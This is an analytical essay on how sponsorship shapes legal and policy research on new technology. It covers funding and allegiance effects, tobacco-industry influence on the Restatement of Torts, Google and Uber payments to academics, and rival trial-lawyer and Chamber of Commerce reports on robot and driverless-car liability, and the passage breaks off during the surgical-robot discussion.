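# Independence of industry-commissioned legal and policy analysis of emerging technology

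## What commissioned legal and policy analysis is

Silverman, Wilson and Goggans wrote *Torts of the Future II* (2018) for the Institute for Legal Reform, the arm of the US Chamber of Commerce (a national business association) that campaigns for limits on lawsuits. The paper examines who should pay when robots and other new machines injure people. All three writers worked at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that says in *Can Robots Be Sued?* (2019) that it has defended companies in product-liability cases for more than a century.

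Commissioned analysis is a legal or policy study that exists because a party with a stake in the outcome asked or paid for it. The sponsor is whoever pays, directly or through an intermediary. Sponsors include companies and trade associations, but also trial lawyers' groups, rival firms and charitable foundations. New technology attracts this kind of work because few courts have ruled on it, so judges and legislative aides with a novel problem tend to use whatever analysis already exists, and that analysis was often written for a client. Readers have difficulty telling whether the payment changed the content.

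### The forms it takes

The robot report is a white paper, a report that its author publishes outside peer review, usually to influence a policy decision. An expert legal opinion is narrower: a professor or senior practitioner states, for a fee, how a court should read a particular statute or contract, and the client files the opinion. Academic consultancy is more a continuing relationship than a document. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking* (Conlow, 2024) describes highly paid consulting for firms as common among academic economists, whose scholarship judges and federal regulators also use. Such a consultant may publish an article that no client ordered, on a subject that clients have paid them to advise on for years.

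Grants to think tanks and university centres are less tied to particular papers, since the sponsor supports a whole programme and may never see a draft. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) announced $7.5 million from Facebook over five years for research on AI ethics. A centre's name can also make its members seem neutral. *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks* (Kanter) describes an unnamed academic at an institute funded by several large technology firms. The academic signed a court brief against one country's enforcement action, then attacked the same action as an expert before the OECD without disclosing that background.

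Some sponsors pay for research during their own lawsuits. While Exxon faced punitive damages (money meant to punish) over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, it helped to fund experiments on how mock jurors set such awards. In 2008 the US Supreme Court listed the studies in a footnote but declined to rely on them because of the funding. Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, think this refusal was misguided.

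### The law that sponsors argue over

Most of these disputes concern tort law, the rules for remedying harm that one party's wrongful act causes another. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes the two main routes to compensation for an accident victim. Negligence is legal responsibility for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. The victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and thereby caused a recognised injury of a kind the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Strict liability applies whether or not anyone was careless, and its best-known example is product liability. There the victim must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused the injury. One justification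 for strict liability is that a business can bear or insure the loss more easily than an individual can.

Suppose a warehouse robot that learns as it works swings into an aisle and breaks a visitor's arm. In negligence, the visitor must show that someone was careless and that the accident was foreseeable, which is difficult if the robot learned the movement after delivery. Product liability doesn't require carelessness, but the maker will argue that the robot wasn't defective when it left the factory. Small changes to either rule would move large sums of money.

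Whether anyone can use these rules also depends on preemption and private rights to sue. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law. Depending on how the federal law is drafted, it may remove state tort claims entirely or leave some in place. A private right to sue lets individuals enforce a statute themselves instead of waiting for a government agency. Illinois's biometric data law contains one, and Silverman and colleagues attribute an "explosion" of consumer class actions to that law.

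The Congressional Research Service (2003) described an earlier round of this debate. One argument was that strict product liability encourages safer goods. Manufacturers and insurers thought many judgments were excessive and wanted one federal law to replace fifty state ones. An author who recommends preemption therefore helps manufacturers, whether paid or not, and an author who recommends a broad private right to sue helps the lawyers who would bring the suits.

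### Five controls

Independence here means the author's freedom to choose the question, reach any conclusion, control the text and publish it. For a particular study, it helps to ask separately who set the question, who picked the author, who had final approval of the text, who could stop publication, and who decided whether to tell readers about the funding.

Feldman, Lemley and colleagues (2016), in *Open Letter on Ethical Norms in Intellectual Property Scholarship*, drafted rules for their own field that address most of these issues. The signatories promised to refuse research whose conclusions a funder dictates, or which a funder may approve or veto before publication for any reason other than protecting someone's confidentiality. They also promised to disclose funding for their own work and for any centre they run. They hoped, but did not promise, that no centre would take a substantial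 share of its money from one source, or from several sources that want the same thing. The letter permits lawyers' work for clients if the document makes clear that its author is acting as an advocate. The pledges are voluntary, and the letter provides no way to enforce them.

In the worst cases, the author has no control over the work. After a 1981 Japanese study linked passive smoking to lung cancer in the wives of heavy smokers, tobacco companies paid academics for a rebuttal. According to *The Perils of Industry Funded Research* (Bero, 2019), the companies framed the questions, designed the study, supplied data, wrote the final paper and hid the extent of their role for decades.

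Partial loss of independence is harder to spot. Bero also describes a researcher whom a drug company paid in the 1980s to compare its thyroid drug with generic versions. She independently concluded that the generics were just as good, but the company took legal action to keep the finding out of print. Coca-Cola's contract for a large study of childhood obesity appears to have allowed much more independence. The investigators write, in *International Study of Childhood Obesity, Lifestyle and the Environment (ISCOLE)*, that the company required the study to be global and otherwise had no part in design, analysis, manuscripts or the decision to publish. That is their own account, and a sponsor with many grants can influence the questions by choosing which studies to fund. *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?*, which mapped the company's funding from 2008 to 2016, found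 that the papers consistently emphasised physical activity over sugar. It also found 471 authors who had declared Coca-Cola funding in print but were missing from the company's published lists.

A law-firm white paper is often the reverse. The client typically sets the question, picks the firm and owns the result, but the client's name is on the cover, as the Chamber's is on the robot report. A professor's article may be independent on the first four counts but give no information on the fifth.

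### Selection and allegiance

A funding effect is a measured link between who pays for studies and what they conclude, as when studies that manufacturers pay for favour manufacturers more often than other studies do. It has two possible sources, which Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) distinguish for expert witnesses in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way (the selection effect), or experts may come to lean that way once a side has hired them (the allegiance effect).

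Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, at least, show allegiance to the side that hires them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 of them to review the same offenders' files, and led them at random to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. Their risk scores tended to favour the side they thought had hired them. The assignment was random, so the difference cannot be explained by each side choosing sympathetic experts. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* attributes allegiance partly to team feeling and partly to a kind of tunnel vision, in which experts give weight to evidence that fits the hiring side's case and disregard the rest.

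Lawyers also select their experts, and experts select which side to work for. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, points out that a competent lawyer rarely needs to shop around, because experts have track records. In one study of birth-injury lawsuits, only 21% of frequent expert witnesses worked about equally often for plaintiffs and defendants. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. Eighteen would work only for the defence, and none would work only for the prosecution. On average, these eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than any other group. Neal suspects that experts in injury cases choose sides in the same way, with those who think tort law has grown out of control working for insurers, but the survey did not test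 this.

The distinction matters because a cure for one effect can leave the other untouched. A contract that guarantees the author's freedom does nothing about selection, since a hand-picked author who sincerely agrees with the sponsor will freely write what the sponsor hoped for. What helps is taking the choice of author away from the sponsor. Allegiance can survive even that, if the neutral author then learns who is paying, and so the remedy is to hide the payer. Robertson's scheme for litigation, first set out in *Blind Expertise* (2010), does both. An intermediary picks an expert without bias, for instance at random from a list of competent people, and conceals which side asked. A party that uses a favourable blinded opinion must also reveal any unfavourable ones it obtained on the same question. (The older idea of having courts appoint experts, Robertson notes, never gained traction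 in America.)

This seems unlikely to work for policy papers. A professor asked to write on federal preemption of state robot law can probably guess who is asking, and no rule stops a trade association from commissioning three memos and publishing only one. The sponsor of the robot report had already done most of its selecting by hiring a firm with a century of defence work, so allegiance may have added little.

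### Framing

Framing is the choice of question, comparison, example and wording that makes one conclusion seem natural. An author can use it to steer the reader even when every sentence is accurate. All writing involves some framing, but it becomes framing bias when it consistently favours the sponsor's interest. In this field, the bias usually concerns who is liable, how large the risk is, and whether the law has a gap.

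Lawyers have compared robots to workplace tools, employees, pets and corporations, and each comparison implies who should pay when a robot injures someone. If the robot is a tool, the victim seeks compensation from the manufacturer; if an employee, from the business that uses it; if a pet, from the owner. If the robot is a legal person, like a corporation, the victim can recover only from whatever assets somebody has given it. An author who dwells on the pet comparison therefore shifts liability to the owner without arguing for it. The question a paper starts with can also favor one side without argument. Galasso and Luo quote an influential complaint from 1990 that American product liability is "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Whether that is true is a fair empirical question, but a paper limited to it will count the inventions lost to lawsuits and not the injuries that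 the threat of lawsuits prevented.

How large a risk seems depends partly on what it is compared with. The Chamber's report compares about 30 American deaths involving robots over 30 years with some 5,000 workplace deaths of all kinds each year. Without the number of people who worked near robots, neither figure gives a death rate. A plaintiff's lawyer could be just as accurate and make the risk seem larger by opening with a single technician whom a robot crushed.

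A regulatory gap is a harm or activity that existing law is said not to cover, and competent people disagree about whether one exists. The British Columbia Law Institute, a Canadian law-reform body, rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new law of torts and proposed adapting the old one, according to its *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024). *Liability for robots I* opens by arguing that a new theory is urgently needed because robots do not respond to the threat of being sued. Neither position reveals a sponsor by itself, so one has to look at what the author proposes to fill the gap with. Denying that a gap exists suits a manufacturer fighting new regulation, but also trial lawyers who want to keep the claims they have. Saying that one exists suits a safety campaigner, but also a company that hopes a new federal statute will override state lawsuits.

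### Why legal analysis is hard to check

A lawyer who distrusts a sponsored memo on preemption usually has no data set to rerun, whereas a chemist who distrusts a sponsored toxicity study can repeat the experiment. The statutes and cases are public, but the memo's argument depends on which ones are chosen and how they are weighed. The lawyer must therefore redo the research, and will end up with a rival argument but seldom a refutation.

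Epstein and King (2002) observe in *The Rules of Inference* that scientists learn to look for evidence against their own theory, while lawyers learn to gather everything that helps their client and draw attention away from the rest. "An attorney who treats a client like a hypothesis would be disbarred," they write. In a preliminary look at recent articles in leading law reviews, they found that virtually all contained some claim about how the world works, and that just under half used evidence to evaluate it. Such claims can be tested, so they are the easiest place to start checking a commissioned paper.

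Journals screen articles less than an outsider might assume. Feldman and colleagues note that most law reviews are not peer-reviewed and that students choose and edit the articles. *Disclosure, Scholarly Ethics, and the Future of Law Reviews* reports that almost 95% of articles gave no information on whether the author had received financial support, which makes a funding effect in legal scholarship very hard to measure. Journals also publish poor work that has no apparent sponsor. Epstein and King recall that in 1973 the Supreme Court cited three law-review studies as convincing evidence that juries of six and twelve decide alike. In one of them, the mock trial was so lopsided that none of the sixteen juries found for the plaintiff.

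### The case for commissioned work

Sponsors have relevant expertise. A robot maker knows how its machines fail, and a firm that has spent decades defending product suits knows which claims plaintiffs will bring next. Sponsors also pay for tedious but useful work that earns professors little credit, such as surveying how each state treats drones. A conclusion that suits a sponsor can also be right. For example, many manufacturers would welcome the British Columbia institute's view that AI needs no wholly new tort law.

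Epstein and Clarke also argue that if judges ignore research because its authors disclosed a sponsor, they reward authors who don't disclose one. The rule is also nearly impossible to apply consistently. In the same opinion that set aside the Exxon-funded studies, the Supreme Court relied on another study. Four of its seven authors worked for the National Center for State Courts, which had received money from the ExxonMobil Foundation for at least twenty years. Epstein and Clarke consider that study sound and think discarding it would be absurd. They want courts to ask instead whether a study is reliable, valid and transparent.

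That seems right for experiments and statistics. It helps less with a white paper made of case law and analogy, which may contain no measurement to test for reliability. In such a paper, the sponsor's name is one of the few clues to which cases the author looked for.

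## What internal documents show about tobacco, Google and Uber

A sponsor's name on a study's cover shows who paid for it. Internal letters and emails can also show what the sponsor's staff wanted from the study, how they chose its author and whether they edited the text. Companies don't normally publish these documents, but courts, journalists and leakers have made public a great many from the cigarette industry and smaller batches about Google and Uber.

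### The tobacco archive

In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed several thousand pages from Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, to Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Congress obtained more, and researchers also got the private papers of a former officer of the parent company, British American Tobacco. Far more came from lawsuits. American states sued the cigarette companies over the cost of treating sick smokers, and the 1998 settlements required the companies to publish the files they had handed over. Glantz's university put them online. In a 2014 court brief, the American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers who represent injured people, put the collection at over 75 million pages.

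Lawsuits also shaped what the collection contains. Plaintiffs asked for files that would help prove what the companies knew about smoking and disease, so the archive has the most material on that subject. The companies could withhold confidential exchanges with their own lawyers, although judges sometimes overruled them. If the archive has no documents on a legal question, that may be only because a claim of privilege succeeded.

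### The American Law Institute

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that now also has a project on liability for AI. Its Restatements summarise the case law of the American states as a set of rules, which courts often adopt. A professor known as the Reporter drafts each Restatement, a governing Council reviews the drafts, and the members debate and vote on them. The Reporter also writes comments that explain each rule and give examples.

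The second Restatement of Torts, published in 1965, spread strict product liability across the United States. Its section 402A makes a commercial seller liable for harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the victim had no contract with that seller. Fourteen states adopted it within three years, and about three times as many within a decade (Pushaw 2025, *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability*). The Restatement's Reporter was William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of his day.

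Cigarette makers already had reason to worry about a general rule of strict liability. Edwin Green, a smoker, sued the American Tobacco Company in December 1957 and died of lung cancer two months later. Such a rule would have helped his family and many others.

Laposata, Barnes and Glantz (2012), in *Tobacco Industry Influence on the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts*, used the archive to reconstruct the industry's response. The trial lawyers' association repeated their account, with dates, in a brief supporting a smoker's lawsuit. The 1958 and 1960 drafts appeared to cover cigarettes, at least by implication. At the Institute's annual meeting in May 1961, a member said the rule would cover tobacco, and nobody disagreed. Tobacco lawyers then wrote to one another about a change to the Restatement that "could possibly have adverse [e]ffects on our cigarette-cancer suits".

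On 28 September the legal committee of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, met to discuss the draft. H. Thomas Austern of the law firm Covington & Burling chaired the committee, and its members were lawyers for the major manufacturers. They found the draft unacceptable and set up a subcommittee to deal with it. In the week of 7 December, Austern and the subcommittee met Prosser and proposed changes.

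The next draft, dated 1 March 1962, added a tobacco example. In a comment on the words "unreasonably dangerous", Prosser explained that a product must be more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. He wrote that "good tobacco" did not meet this test just because smoking might damage people's health, but that tobacco mixed with a drug such as marijuana might. He treated whiskey and butter the same way, applying the rule to contaminated products but not to good ones, even though those can also make people ill. The members gave final approval in 1964 without discussing where the tobacco example had come from.

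The wording changed within three months of the meeting, in the direction the lawyers wanted, but it is less clear that the lawyers caused the change. *The Unappreciated Congruity of the Second and Third Torts Reinstatements* (Green, 2009) reprints part of the May 1961 debate, in which Prosser told members how the word "defective" had got into the rule. The Council had raised products that are dangerous even when properly made, such as whiskey, some drugs and "cigarettes, which cause lung cancer", so it wanted the rule to require that something be wrong with the product. Prosser said he had been "rather indifferent" to the change but had accepted it. A motion to delete the word failed.

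This exchange took place about seven months before Prosser met the tobacco lawyers. The Council, not Austern, had therefore already put to him the idea that ordinary cigarettes should fall outside the rule. Prosser did not name the Council members who raised cigarettes, so the transcript does not show whether any of them had tobacco clients. The lawyers may still have won something valuable, because an example that names tobacco leaves much less room to argue about whether a cigarette is defective than a general requirement of a defect does.

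The language about health also differs. In 1961 Prosser spoke of cigarettes "which cause lung cancer", but in 1962 he wrote only that the effects of smoking "may be harmful". The softer phrase suited an industry then publicly disputing the link with cancer. The comparison is weak evidence of influence, though, because the first remark was an aside in a debate that had members laughing. Prosser also hedged the butter example, adding "if such be the case" before mentioning cholesterol and heart attacks.

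Keith Hylton, a law professor, rejects the claim that Prosser gave in to the lobby. In a 2013 review for Jotwell, a website where academics discuss new scholarship, he called the evidence "largely circumstantial". He pointed out that many people lobby Reporters and that Prosser was unusually careful about doctrine. Under a test based on what consumers expect, Prosser could reasonably have concluded that cigarettes passed, since by the mid-1960s the public had heard a lot about the dangers. That argument works well for people who started smoking after the warnings appeared, but less well for Edwin Green's generation, who started when few buyers expected cancer. Hylton does accept the paper's broader point that the Institute is more open to lobbying than courts are, and he considers this a serious problem.

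Another innocent explanation, which Pushaw defends, is that Prosser and his advisers had only manufacturing defects in mind, meaning products that left the factory different from what the maker intended. On that view, an ordinary cigarette falls outside the rule because it is exactly what the maker intended, and Prosser could have reached that conclusion without any lobbying. Green argues instead that the drafters cared about how dangerous a product was in normal use, and paid little attention to whether the fault lay in design or manufacture.

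Green also shows that exempting tobacco was a choice. Page Keeton, one of Prosser's own advisers, wrote in 1963 that making the sellers of cigarettes, whiskey and cosmetics pay for the few people they injure "may be sound social policy". Roger Traynor, the California judge who had led the movement for strict liability, was sympathetic to holding cigarette makers liable for the period before anyone understood the danger. If Prosser had heard as much from Keeton's side as from Austern's, he might have left the question to the courts. Most likely, Prosser already leaned towards the exemption and the lawyers helped him make it explicit in the text.

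### What the tobacco example did in court

In 1969 the American Tobacco Company finally defeated the Green family's claim, in part because of section 402A. Laposata and colleagues argue that the exemption helped the industry avoid paying damages in any product-liability suit until 1997, when it settled with non-smoking flight attendants for $300 million. They conclude that courts should not apply the Restatements in smokers' cases against tobacco companies. South Carolina wrote the comments to section 402A into its statutes as a guide to legislative intent.

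Other evidence suggests that the example mattered less. The trial lawyers' brief quotes a federal court that said in 2000 it knew of no case in which a judge had dismissed a cigarette claim solely because of the comment. The association was asking a court to disregard the comment, so it had an interest in finding it unimportant, but the quotation is from a judge. Cigarette makers also had other defences, above all that smokers had chosen to smoke.

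More than fifty years after the meeting with Prosser, R.J. Reynolds was still relying on the "good tobacco" sentence, arguing that it barred a claim by Barbara Izzarelli, who began smoking Salem cigarettes at about twelve and lost her larynx to cancer at thirty-six. She had persuaded a jury that the company manipulated the nicotine in Salems so that smokers would need more of them and inhale more tar. The jury put 42% of the responsibility on her and 58% on the company, which left her with almost $8 million in compensation before punitive damages and interest. In *Barbara A. Izzarelli v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*, McDonald (2016) wrote for the majority of the Connecticut Supreme Court that the sentence did not bar the claim. Connecticut courts had used the comment's definition of "unreasonably dangerous" for decades, he wrote, but had never referred to its examples.

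### The Institute's answer

Roberta Ramo and Lance Liebman, then the Institute's president and director, published a reply in 2013. They cited a rule that members must "leave our clients at the door", and called it a point of honour that members state what they personally believe. They thought it equally important that the Institute hear every significant point of view. In *ALI responds to criticism by Center for Tobacco Control* (2013), a blog post, an elected member of the Institute quoted the reply and found it inadequate. The member wrote that lawyers choose their clients as much as clients choose them, and that lawyers grow loyal to their clients.

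The rule about clients covers what members do in the Institute's debates. It offers little protection against a private meeting between a Reporter and a trade association's lawyers, who came on behalf of their clients and would have had no reason to hide it. A Reporter's openness to such meetings is a virtue if every side has access, but nobody has produced evidence that Prosser had a comparable meeting with lawyers for smokers in 1961.

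When the Institute rewrote its product-liability rules in the 1990s, it dropped the tobacco exemption. Its members voted to remove tobacco from a comment that would have shielded makers of common but dangerous products from liability for their design. Laposata and colleagues nevertheless believe the new version left smokers with nearly insurmountable obstacles to suing. It requires most people who sue over a product's design to prove that the maker could reasonably have made it safer, which is hard to do for cigarettes.

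The Institute had appointed James Henderson and Aaron Twerski as Reporters for the new rules. According to the same blog post, both had consulted for defendants and had already argued in print that product liability had gone too far. This looks like the selection that Murrie and Boccaccini describe among expert witnesses, except that the Institute chose the Reporters and no company needed to pay for the result. The member, a plaintiffs' lawyer, was unsure whether the Institute should have balanced the team, but wanted it at least to disclose the Reporters' clients.

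### Lawyers who chose the science

Cigarette companies also needed scientists, and their lawyers had more direct control over this work. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study by Bero, Glantz and others in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined the Brown & Williamson papers, which included confidential research reports and memos between the industry's lawyers. The industry had publicly described a review process for the outside research it funded, but lawyers helped choose the projects, and scientific merit played little role. The industry used the results to generate good publicity and to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking. It also tried to influence policymakers with them, sometimes secretly.

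A company's control over which research it funds leaves few traces in the finished papers. Suppose a company's lawyers receive twenty proposals about the causes of lung disease, ten on smoking and ten on genes, viruses or air pollution, and fund only the ten that aren't about smoking. Every funded scientist could work honestly and publish freely. A reader might find no errors in the papers, but would still overestimate how much lung disease has causes other than smoking.

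In 2006 Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who heard the US government's racketeering case against the cigarette companies, found that lawyers had played an "absolutely central role" in the industry's deception. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, whose lawyers wrote the Chamber of Commerce's 2018 white paper on robots, was one of the industry's principal law firms. That history explains why a tobacco historian might ask which questions the client left out, though it is not evidence against the paper.

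### The economists' network

In the 1980s the Tobacco Institute wanted newspapers to publish arguments against cigarette taxes under the names of local professors. *Cash for Comments Economists Network*, on the wiki SourceWatch, describes how the institute arranged this. Contributors compiled SourceWatch's pages on the network from the tobacco archive, and the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity, paid for the wiki's tobacco section from 2006 to 2009. SourceWatch describes in detail how the network operated, but it's less dependable on totals, and its pages are inconsistent about fees.

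The organisers were Robert Tollison, an economist at George Mason University, and James Savarese, who had worked in public relations. They aimed to have at least one economics professor in each state. In June 1984, according to SourceWatch, they got thirteen economists to write opinion articles against excise taxes on cigarettes. Each economist sent the draft to the Tobacco Institute, whose staff revised it and cleared it with lawyers. The economist then got the text back with instructions to place it in a particular local newspaper. The money passed through a research centre at George Mason, so the industry's name did not appear on the payments.

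According to SourceWatch's index of the documents, the organisers paid an economist only after receiving proof of publication and a copy of a letter to a local member of Congress. One SourceWatch page puts the average payment at $1,000 to $3,000 per article or appearance, and another gives a range of about $700 to $3,000 over the years. Members could also earn money by testifying at hearings on smoking bans and cigarette taxes. The organisers, who had an interest in impressing their client, claimed to have recruited 42 professors by the end of 1985, but some soon dropped out. The network also briefly included Paul Lansing, an associate professor of law at the University of Iowa, according to SourceWatch.

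The economists had almost no independence. The sponsor chose the subject and the author, could change the text, and paid only for articles that were published. The newspaper's readers learned none of this. They would also not have known that professors in other states were submitting similar articles to their local papers, which made a campaign look like a series of separate opinions.

Even so, the money may not have changed many of the economists' minds. The organisers recruited from the Public Choice Society, whose members apply economics to the behaviour of politicians and voters and are often sceptical of government. Many of them probably disliked excise taxes already. The Tobacco Institute bought an article that a professor might never have got round to writing, on a date that suited its lobbyists and with wording its lawyers had approved. The professor could easily have been sincere,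 and the more important deception was about how the article came to be written.

### Google's wish lists

In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Paying Professors*, Brody Mullins and Jack Nicas (2017) reported that Google had made payments of $5,000 to $400,000 to academics who wrote about legal questions it faced, such as competition and copyright. They used public-records laws to obtain thousands of pages of emails from more than a dozen university professors. Some professors showed Google their papers before publication and accepted suggestions from the company, and not all of them disclosed the funding.

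Two former insiders, one of them a lobbyist, told the reporters that Google staff in Washington drew up wish lists of academic papers, with working titles, abstracts and budgets, and then looked for professors willing to write them. If this is accurate, Google sometimes chose a paper's question, and roughly its answer, before finding an author. This account relies on the two people's memories, while the evidence about payments and advance drafts comes from the emails.

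Sometimes the idea for a study came from the professor. Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, proposed a copyright study that he thought Google would find useful, and received $18,830 for it. His 2012 paper did not mention the money, which he told the *Journal* was an oversight. He also said that Google had attached no conditions and that the funding had not affected his findings. Another law professor turned the company's money down. It is unclear how many others did, since professors seldom have a reason to publicise an offer they declined.

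Google replied that it had always valued the "independence and integrity" of universities and was happy to support researchers in computer science and policy. It added that it wanted to help amplify people who favoured an open internet. A company can do this without dictating what scholars write, by funding those who already agree with it and promoting their work. In written answers to Congress about whether Google was a monopoly, Eric Schmidt, then its chairman, cited an author Google had funded and did not mention the funding. In the same week as the *Journal*'s report, a watchdog group published a count of papers with Google funding.

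### Uber's economists

In July 2022 the *Guardian* and other news organisations began reporting on more than 124,000 leaked Uber documents from 2013 to 2017. The source was Mark MacGann, who had run the company's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In the *Guardian* article *Uber paid academics six-figure sums for research to feed to the media*, Felicity Lawrence (2022) described deals Uber made with economists in Europe and the United States while regulators in many cities were trying to restrain the company. One French economist asked for €100,000. Uber's lobbyists planned to give the research to politicians and journalists as evidence that its service was good for drivers and the economy.

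Jill Hazelbaker, Uber's head of public affairs, said the company would not make excuses for past behaviour that was "clearly not in line with our present values", and asked the public to judge it on the five years since. She was responding to the leak as a whole, which also covered secret lobbying of ministers and a "kill switch" that cut off police access to Uber's computers during raids. She did not say whether Uber thought it had done anything wrong in paying economists.

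One of Uber's American studies had better safeguards than anything in the tobacco files. Alan Krueger, a Princeton economist who had advised President Obama, wrote *An Analysis of the Labor Market for Uber's Driver-Partners in the United States* (2015) with Jonathan Hall, an Uber employee. They disclosed on the first page that Uber had paid Krueger under a contract that gave him full discretion over the content.

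Krueger and Hall still depended on Uber for their data. They reported that Uber drivers in the cities they studied earned about $19 an hour, while employed taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned about $13. The Uber figure did not subtract the cost of the car, fuel and insurance, which Uber drivers pay themselves. Krueger and Hall pointed this out, but a journalist could repeat the two numbers without the explanation. A contract that protects an author's text does not give the author information that the sponsor has chosen not to collect or share, and it does not limit how the sponsor's press office uses the result.

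### Where the documents run out

Internal papers are excellent evidence of payment and fairly good evidence of intent. People have less reason to disguise what they want when writing for colleagues than when writing for the public, but they do have reason to boast. A lobbyist who tells a client that a network has 42 professors, or that a report will change a minister's mind, is also justifying a fee. Claims of influence therefore need outside support, such as a change in a draft or testimony from the person the lobbyist set out to persuade.

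It's harder to learn what an author would have written without the money. The economists may have opposed cigarette taxes anyway, and Heald may have reached the same view of copyright. An author's earlier work can help, since a scholar who took the same position before the first payment probably did not take it for the money. Successive drafts can help too. Historians have both for Prosser, along with a transcript and the lobbyists' letters, but they still disagree about how much difference the December meeting made. For most commissioned papers, no outsider has seen even an early draft.

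The cases that have become public are not a representative sample. Smokers and states sued the tobacco companies because they already suspected deceit. The *Journal* asked for emails about Google because competition authorities were investigating the company. American public-records laws cover state universities but not private ones such as Stanford or Harvard. MacGann leaked files from a period that Uber now disowns. One can't tell from these cases what share of companies edit the work of scholars they pay, or whether robot makers do it at all.

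The sample is also lopsided. No court has forced trial lawyers' associations, or the foundations that fund criticism of industry, to publish anything like the tobacco archive, so their private conduct can't be compared with the cigarette makers'. The case of the member who criticised the Institute's reply suggests what such files might contain. He worked as a plaintiffs' lawyer for thirty years, and in two law reviews he attacked the Institute's new product-liability rules as too friendly to industry. His clients included the Association of Trial Lawyers of America (later renamed the American Association for Justice). He was not required to tell his readers this, and he disclosed his client list only years later, on his blog.

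## Two opposed sponsors on robots and driverless cars

Most readers of a commissioned report will never see the emails behind it, but they can compare it with a report on the same subject from a sponsor who wants the opposite result. Where both reports describe the same accident or cite the same study, readers can see what each one includes that the other leaves out.

Trial lawyers and business groups have sponsored opposing reports on robots and driverless cars. The American Association for Justice's *Driven to Safety* (2017), published in February, presented the trial lawyers' case. In March, *Torts of the Future* (Silverman, Goldberg and Wilson, 2017) presented the case for business on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, and directly criticised the trial lawyers' report. Lawyers at Silverman, Goldberg and Wilson's firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote a sequel on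 robots in April 2018. That May, a special edition of *Torts of the Future* (Silverman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) combined the driverless-car material from the first report and its sequel.

A single pair of reports shows a contrast between two sponsors, but not how often commissioned reports lean towards their sponsors, because these two weren't drawn at random from a larger collection. Judging which one strays further from a fair account requires checking both against the underlying facts, or against an analysis by someone with less at stake.

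### Who gains

The Chamber's members include the companies that injured people would sue, and those companies gain from nearly everything its lawyers recommend. The Chamber was also lobbying for the same things. Tim Day, for the Chamber's technology centre, and Lisa Rickard, then president of the institute that commissioned the reports, wrote to Greg Walden, a congressman whose committee was working on a self-driving bill. They supported the committee's efforts to limit "excessive litigation" and complained of "entrepreneurial plaintiffs lawyers".

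American injury lawyers usually take a share of what their clients win, so they gain from rules that make it easier to sue. Driverless cars threaten much of their work, since fewer crashes mean fewer clients. Silverman and colleagues emphasize this threat, quoting a legal journalist who wrote that such lawyers fear "their business may dry up", but they don't describe their own sponsor's interest in similar terms.

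Easier lawsuits also help the injured, and lower liability also helps everyone on the road if it brings safer cars to market sooner. The defence firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, has mixed interests too, because it earns money when people sue its clients and would lose work if the Chamber got everything it wanted.

### Deaths in factories

Both sponsors describe the death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker whom a robot arm killed at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. A jury awarded his family $10 million against the robot's manufacturer. The trial lawyers explain that the jury blamed a lack of safety measures, but Silverman and colleagues give no reason for the verdict. They mention that Williams had gone to fetch parts himself after the machine malfunctioned, which the trial lawyers leave out. That detail could help either side, since manufacturers are normally responsible for malfunctions,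 while a worker who walks into a robot's path may share the blame.

They differ in the same way over the 2015 death of a young technician who was installing a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. The Chamber's lawyers mention him in an endnote and say the cause was possibly human error. The trial lawyers cite his death as an example of an instinct to blame people instead of machines. They quote an artificial intelligence expert who thought the accident "more forgivable" because the safety guard was software and the man was still setting it up.

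The sponsors' death counts do not follow their interests. A low count suits the Chamber and a high one suits the trial lawyers, but the trial lawyers' count of at least 27 deaths since Williams is lower than the Chamber's count of about 30.

The Chamber's figure comes from a search of federal accident reports between March 1988 and March 2018, and amounts to roughly one death a year. The endnote for that figure also cites a *New York Times* article, likewise based on federal statistics, that counted at least 33 deaths between 1996 and 2011, or about two a year. The two counts can't both be complete, because the Chamber's 30-year period includes all of the newspaper's and so should have at least as many deaths. The Chamber's main text doesn't mention this discrepancy.

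Doubling the rate would still leave robot deaths rare beside the 5,000 workplace deaths a year that the Chamber cites. The next endnote gives a closer comparison. About 15% of workplace deaths in 2016 came from contact with objects and equipment, the category that includes robots. That is roughly 750 people, so two robot deaths would still be a tiny share. The Chamber's conclusion therefore holds for the factories of the time. But its lawyers put the smaller of two inconsistent numbers in the text and the larger in an endnote, without explaining the difference. They deserve credit for printing the larger one, which few readers would otherwise have found.

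### Surgical robots

The two sponsors seem furthest apart on Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, a machine that lets a surgeon at a console operate through small incisions. According to Silverman and colleagues, in late 2017 the company faced 43 individual product-liability suits and one joint suit by 55 patients. The American Association for Justice reports that by 2014 the company had admitted knowing of as many as 3,000 claims.

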